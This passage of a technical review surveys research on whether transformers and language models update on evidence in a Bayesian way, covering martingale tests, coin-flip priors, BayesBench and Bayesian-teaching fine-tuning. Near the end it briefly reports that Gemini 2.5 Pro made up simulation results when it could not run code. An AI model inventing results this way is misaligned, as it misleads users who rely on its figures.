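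They avoided the noise by training small transformers on flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases. A coin has only two possible next outcomes, so the average prediction after one more flip can be calculated exactly. They trained one network for 600 steps and another for 50,000. They had tried to test a condition on TabPFN, and neither network met it at the strength their theory needed. Both were consistent with a newer condition that lets upward and downward drifts cancel. For example, drifts of 1/2, −1/3, 1/4, −1/5 and so on have a finite sum, but the sum of their absolute values is infinite. The network trained for 600 steps still showed some bias.

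These conditions matter because they guarantee that the predictions settle down, which makes a martingale posterior possible. Fortini and colleagues use them to estimate the posterior's spread without generating any data. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in the prediction after the $k$-th real observation, their estimate of the variance after $n$ observations is

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}k^2\Delta_k^2.$$

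Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $p$, and let $x_k$ be 1 if the $k$-th flip is heads and 0 if it is tails. Under a uniform prior, that flip changes the predicted probability of heads by $\Delta_k \approx (x_k-p)/k$. The average of $k^2\Delta_k^2$ is then about $p(1-p)$, so the formula gives $p(1-p)/n$, which is the correct posterior variance for large $n$.

The resulting posteriors work fairly well, even though nobody has verified the conditions for TabPFN. Ng and colleagues built regions that should contain the true parameters 95% of the time. The regions contained them 90% to 100% of the time in 16 linear regression problems and 78% to 100% in 14 classification problems. In most of these problems, the estimates stabilised within 500 generated rows. These results are good evidence that any drift is small enough for practical use, but they don't show the predictions are exactly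 consistent, because an inconsistent method can also produce regions that contain the true parameters.

### Building consistency into a model

An architecture can guarantee that predictions don't depend on the order of past items. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin flips with four kinds of positional encoding and with none. Without positional encoding, reordering the flips changed the predictions only by rounding error. But all five designs had similar average loss over orderings, about 0.002 bits per flip above the Bayesian reference.

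Chlon and colleagues describe the network without positional encoding as exactly exchangeable, but ignoring past order meets only one of the two conditions. The predictor that squares the odds also uses nothing but the counts. If $f(h,t)$ is the probability of heads after $h$ heads and $t$ tails, exchangeability also requires

$$f(h,t)\,\big[1-f(h+1,t)\big]=\big[1-f(h,t)\big]\,f(h,t+1).$$

This equation links the prediction at each pair of counts to the predictions one flip later. The architectures of TabPFN and of Chlon and colleagues' network don't enforce it, so these networks can satisfy it only by learning accurate predictions. Averaging a language model's predictions over orderings doesn't enforce the equation either.

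The updating rule that Nagler and Rügamer switched to adjusts the prediction after each observation using a copula, a function that describes how two quantities depend on each other. The rule has the martingale property exactly, but its predictions depend on the order of the data, so users have to average over orderings.

Consistency also doesn't make a method accurate. In Fortini and colleagues' tests on count data, the bands from Nagler and Rügamer's method should have contained the whole true curve 95% of the time, but they never did once there were 500 observations. The Bayesian bootstrap also has the martingale property. Because it can only repeat items already in the sequence, which it draws at random, its 95% regions contained the true parameters only 46% to 66% of the time on Ng and colleagues' seven simulated linear regression problems.

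Falck and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, the smaller GPT-3, instead of designing a new architecture. They trained it on 10,000 sequences of flips from coins with random biases, and separately on disease records with random probabilities. The fine-tuned models came closer to the martingale property but still failed some of the tests.

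## How large language models update on evidence in the prompt

The martingale tests compare a model's predictions only with one another. To check whether a language model also responds correctly to new evidence, researchers show it data step by step and compare its probabilities with a Bayesian reference. The model's own prior is unknown, so they assume one, estimate one from the model's answers, or state one in the prompt.

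### Priors that favour heads

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) prompted small open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". They rescaled each model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" to add up to one. Across 50 wordings, every model favoured heads.

They then stated the coin's bias in the prompt. Base models, which have only been pretrained, gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% whatever the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions, did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%. A Bayesian would ignore such a statement only if they gave it almost no credence.

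Actual flips had more effect. Three flips clearly improved Llama 3.1 8B's predictions, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias.

A model's first prediction reveals the mean of its prior, but later predictions are needed to tell how strong the prior is. Suppose a model starts by giving heads a probability of 0.7. If its prior is equivalent to having seen seven heads and three tails, observing one tail lowers the probability to 7/11, or about 0.64. If the prior is equivalent to only 0.7 heads and 0.3 tails, one tail lowers it to 0.35.

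### Discounting older flips

To study how the models update, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. A Bayesian who assumes that this probability is fixed would end up with an estimate near 0.5. The models followed the change much more closely.

Gupta and colleagues described this with a discounted update. The predictor keeps two numbers, $a$ for heads and $b$ for tails, and predicts heads with probability $a/(a+b)$. At each flip it multiplies both numbers by a discount $\gamma$ and then adds one to the number for the face that came up. With $\gamma=1$ and a start of $a=b=1$, this is the uniform-prior Bayesian. Smaller values make it forget faster:

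| Flips seen | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=0.88$ | $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Heads, heads | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Heads, heads, heads | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Heads, heads, heads, tails | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

In a long sequence, the weights of past flips sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and each new flip moves the prediction a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the way towards that flip's outcome. With $\gamma=0.8$, this is the rule from the previous section that has the martingale property but does not follow from any prior over fixed coins.

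The best-fitting discounts differed widely between models:

| Model | Base: discount | Base: flips remembered | Instruction-tuned: discount | Instruction-tuned: flips remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning generally makes models rely more on recent flips, but it has the opposite effect on Mistral. They also attribute most departures from Bayesian prediction to poor priors rather than faulty updates. The fitted discounts are hard to reconcile with that conclusion, at least for a fixed coin, because a predictor with an effective memory of two flips can never converge on the coin's bias, however good its prior.

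A fitted discount is weaker evidence for Bayesian updating than a match with predictions fixed in advance. The formula ranges from exact Bayesian prediction at $\gamma=1$ to repeating the latest flip at $\gamma=0$, so some value of $\gamma$ will roughly fit almost any predictor that favours recent flips. Feder and Urbanke calculated their Bayesian predictions from the source and did not adjust them to fit each network.

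The coin's bias did change in this experiment, so a Bayesian who allowed for changes would also discount old flips. Such a Bayesian would forget quickly after a surprising run and slowly while the coin seemed stable, whereas a constant $\gamma$ means forgetting at a fixed rate. A better test would be to fit $\gamma$ on one set of sequences and then use it to predict the model's behaviour on sequences that change at other times or not at all.

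Gupta and colleagues also tested whether attention determines how much each coin flip affects the model's estimate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the total attention to a stretch of flips had almost no correlation with where the estimate fell in the Bayesian posterior. The model could still have a circuit that counts flips, because such a circuit depends on where particular heads attend and what they copy rather than on total attention.

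### Estimating a prior by repeated questioning

Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths adapted a method from psychology to recover a language model's whole prior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, describe how it works for coins:

1. Tell the model how many of ten flips were heads, and ask it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips.
2. Treat the answer as an estimate of the coin's bias, and simulate ten new flips from a coin with that bias.
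3. Give the model the new result in a fresh prompt, and repeat many times.

If the model draws each estimate at random from its posterior, the estimates eventually follow its prior. This happens because drawing a bias from the prior, flipping a coin with that bias and then drawing a new bias from the posterior leaves the distribution of biases unchanged.

Zhu and Griffiths obtained a prior in which nearly every coin always lands the same way. Cui and Yu showed that a model with no prior could produce this result, a "false prior", by repeating the observed frequency. Suppose the first prompt reports seven heads in ten flips. The model answers 70, and the next ten flips are simulated from that answer. They might contain eight heads, in which case the model then answers 80. Once a simulation produces all heads or all tails, every later simulation in the chain repeats that result. The average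 across chains stays at seven heads, so 70% of chains end at all heads and 30% at all tails.

Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting number, because a true prior should not depend on it. GPT-4o mini failed this test, and its results matched those of a model that repeats frequencies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each gave the same distribution from every starting number. The distributions from the two Claude models centred on a fair coin. When Cui and Yu asked about life expectancy instead, every model gave similar distributions from different starting numbers.

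Passing the test doesn't prove that the distribution is the prior. GPT-4o's chains always converged on coins that land heads, but only because GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, which kept the chains from getting stuck at all tails. The method can also recover the wrong prior from an exact Bayesian predictor. If a predictor with a uniform prior always reports its posterior mean instead of a random draw from the posterior, its estimates settle into the same distribution from every start, but that distribution is narrower than the prior, with a standard deviation of 0.22 instead of 0.29.

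### Under-reaction and over-reaction

A wrong prior and a wrong update have different effects as evidence accumulates. Suppose a coin has bias 0.25 and exactly a quarter of the flips are heads:

| Flips seen | Uniform prior | Prior worth 7 heads and 3 tails | Uniform prior, but odds squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

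The error from the heads-favouring prior fades, while the error from squaring the odds remains.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found lasting errors when they tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 100 coin flips, usually one per message, and predicted the next flip. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that the coin's bias was unknown and gave the running totals of heads and tails, so the models didn't have to count.

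Larger models distinguished coin biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 more clearly than smaller ones, but they often moved too far towards 0 or 1, while the smaller models often stayed too close to 1/2. After 100 flips, any moderate prior gives nearly the same answer, so a poor prior can't easily explain the larger models' over-reaction.

The way the question was asked might explain some of this. The researchers asked the model to answer A or B and took the probabilities of those two tokens as its beliefs. If a coin lands heads 25% of the time, someone who wants to be right as often as possible should always answer tails. A model trained to give the best answer may do something similar even if it has estimated the coin's bias correctly. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that such questions don't directly measure a model's internal beliefs.

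How the flips were divided among messages also mattered. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance from the Bayesian prediction was 0.26 with one flip per message, 0.15 with ten per message and 0.18 with all the flips in one message. The evidence was the same in each case, so no single prior over coins can account for the differences. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports that the beliefs researchers elicited from a Llama model varied more with the framing of the task than those from a GPT model did.

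The evidence on scale is mixed. Gupta and colleagues tested Pythia base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found that size made little difference to their priors, but the largest model often used the flips less well than smaller ones. Samanta and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show whether scale or the extra training causes the over-reaction. They cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after further training. Comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of each model on the same questions would help separate the effects of scale and extra training.

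### Inferring a hidden type and predicting from it

In another BayesBench task, the model saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then predicted the user's rating of another film. The prompt gave each type's average rating of each of the 50 films and identified films by labels instead of titles and genres. The table gives the average total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones, which ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

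| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The largest models were best at inferring the type but among the worst at forecasting the rating. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use what the models have inferred. When the prompt stated the model's own best guess at the type, some of the predicted ratings improved, but the gains were small and uneven.

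The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the Bayesian reference had more information than the models. It used the full distribution of ratings for each type, including ratings of the new film, which the prompt left out. Even a perfect reasoner who knew the user's type couldn't have matched it.

This doesn't explain why larger models did worse, since all the models were given the same information. The larger models may have put too much probability on a single rating. Suppose the Bayesian forecast gives two, three, four and five stars probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.25. A model that puts all its probability on four stars is at a distance of 0.60 from that forecast, although its average rating is only 0.2 stars too high.

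The other two tasks used ordinary language and had no exact reference. In one, models judged who was at fault in 100 conflicts that people had described on Reddit. They blamed the poster less when they talked with a simulated poster than when they only read the facts. This bias was strongest early on, and larger models reduced it as more evidence arrived. The poster's tone (neutral, apologetic or defensive) did not significantly affect the final verdicts.

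In the other task, models rated the urgency of 100 medical cases. The simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By mid-conversation, the best models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80, but they did not reliably use that estimate to judge urgency. Even with accurate patients, the models classified 54% to 95% of urgent cases as emergencies. Caution could explain that error, but it can't explain why larger models also tended to classify cases that needed observation as routine.

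### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether training could improve how models update on evidence. In their main task, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of 624 simulated users has a fixed set of preferences, which the model must infer over five rounds.

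A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts with every set of preferences equally likely and updates exactly by Bayes' rule. Guessing would be right 33% of the time on new flights, and the program's accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Most of the language models barely improved, with GPT-4.1 Mini going from 40% to 42%. The best of them, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%.

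Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three smaller models in two ways. One version learned to recommend the flight the user chose, and the other learned to copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The models had no training on hotels or shopping.

| Model and training | Flights, one round | Flights, five rounds | Hotels | Web shopping |
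|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, true choices | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian Assistant | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B, true choices | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian Assistant | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, true choices | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
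| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian Assistant | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

Imitating a fallible assistant works better than learning the right answers, perhaps because the right answers are noisier. Early in a conversation, users with the same history can want different flights, so their true choices are a noisy guide to the best recommendation. The assistant has already averaged over the possible users, which removes most of that noise. By the log-loss identity, enough true choices would also push a model towards the posterior predictive, but with only ten training conversations per user, the noise could matter a great deal.

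The transfer to web shopping is more impressive than the transfer to the hotel task, which has much the same structure as the flight task. Web shopping involves real product descriptions, and an exact Bayesian solution for it is hard to write down. But accuracy on web shopping doesn't show how close the models came to Bayesian prediction, and Qwen gained almost as much from training on true choices.

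Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. The original models did well from the start, probably because most people like cheap flights, but did not improve over the rounds. The fine-tuned models improved. Those trained on the Bayesian Assistant outperformed it because people's choices did not always fit their stated preferences, and the assistant did not allow for this.

Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded beliefs from these fine-tuned models. The Gemma model trained on the assistant agreed with the assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, and the one trained on true choices did so 69% of the time. Recommendations calculated from the decoded beliefs agreed with the assistant's 86% of the time for the first model and 78% for the second. The first model's remaining errors therefore come mostly from its beliefs, or from errors in decoding them.

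The quality of the teacher matters more than how easy it is to imitate. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), models trained to copy Llama 3.1 70B reached a lower validation loss than models trained to copy Bayesian teachers, because Llama was more predictable. But Llama chose the most informative question only 30% of the time in one of the two tasks, and almost never in the other.

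### Models that reason before answering

Asking the models to reason step by step did not meaningfully help in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Newer models are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the results are very different.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models with reasoning on and off. The models had to identify an invented protein from experimental results. The prompt gave the prior over eight kinds of protein and all the probabilities needed to interpret each result, so only one posterior was correct.

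Without reasoning, the models' posteriors were far from the correct one. After six experiments, the probability they assigned to the true protein was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than that assigned by a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, their posteriors were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian agent. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

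This is strong evidence that language models can apply Bayes' rule when they have time to work through it, but not that their immediate predictions are Bayesian, since the same models failed when they had to answer at once. The task also differs from ordinary in-context learning because the prompt stated the prior and the likelihoods, which a model usually has to supply itself.

A game of twenty questions came closer to that situation. The model had to guess an animal, and Filbry and colleagues built the reference from the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. This tests whether the model combines its judgements correctly, even if they are wrong. Reasoning greatly reduced the inconsistencies, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

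Consistency also depends on whether a model's earlier answers are in its context. Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% with critics and the same film scoring at least 90%, where the second can't be less likely than the first. For almost every combination of model and probability rule, more than half of the sets of answers broke the rule when they asked the questions in separate conversations. When they asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

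*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) similarly found that GPT-5 broke fewer rules of probability than people did when judging the 2020 US election. For example, its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to one. These tests check whether probabilities are consistent with each other, and a model can pass them while responding too strongly or too weakly to new evidence.

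In a harder version of the protein task, the posterior had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that it needed a simulation, but without a way to run one, it made up the results, and its posterior was far off. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation, and its posterior was close to the reference. They did not test the strongest closed models of late 2026.
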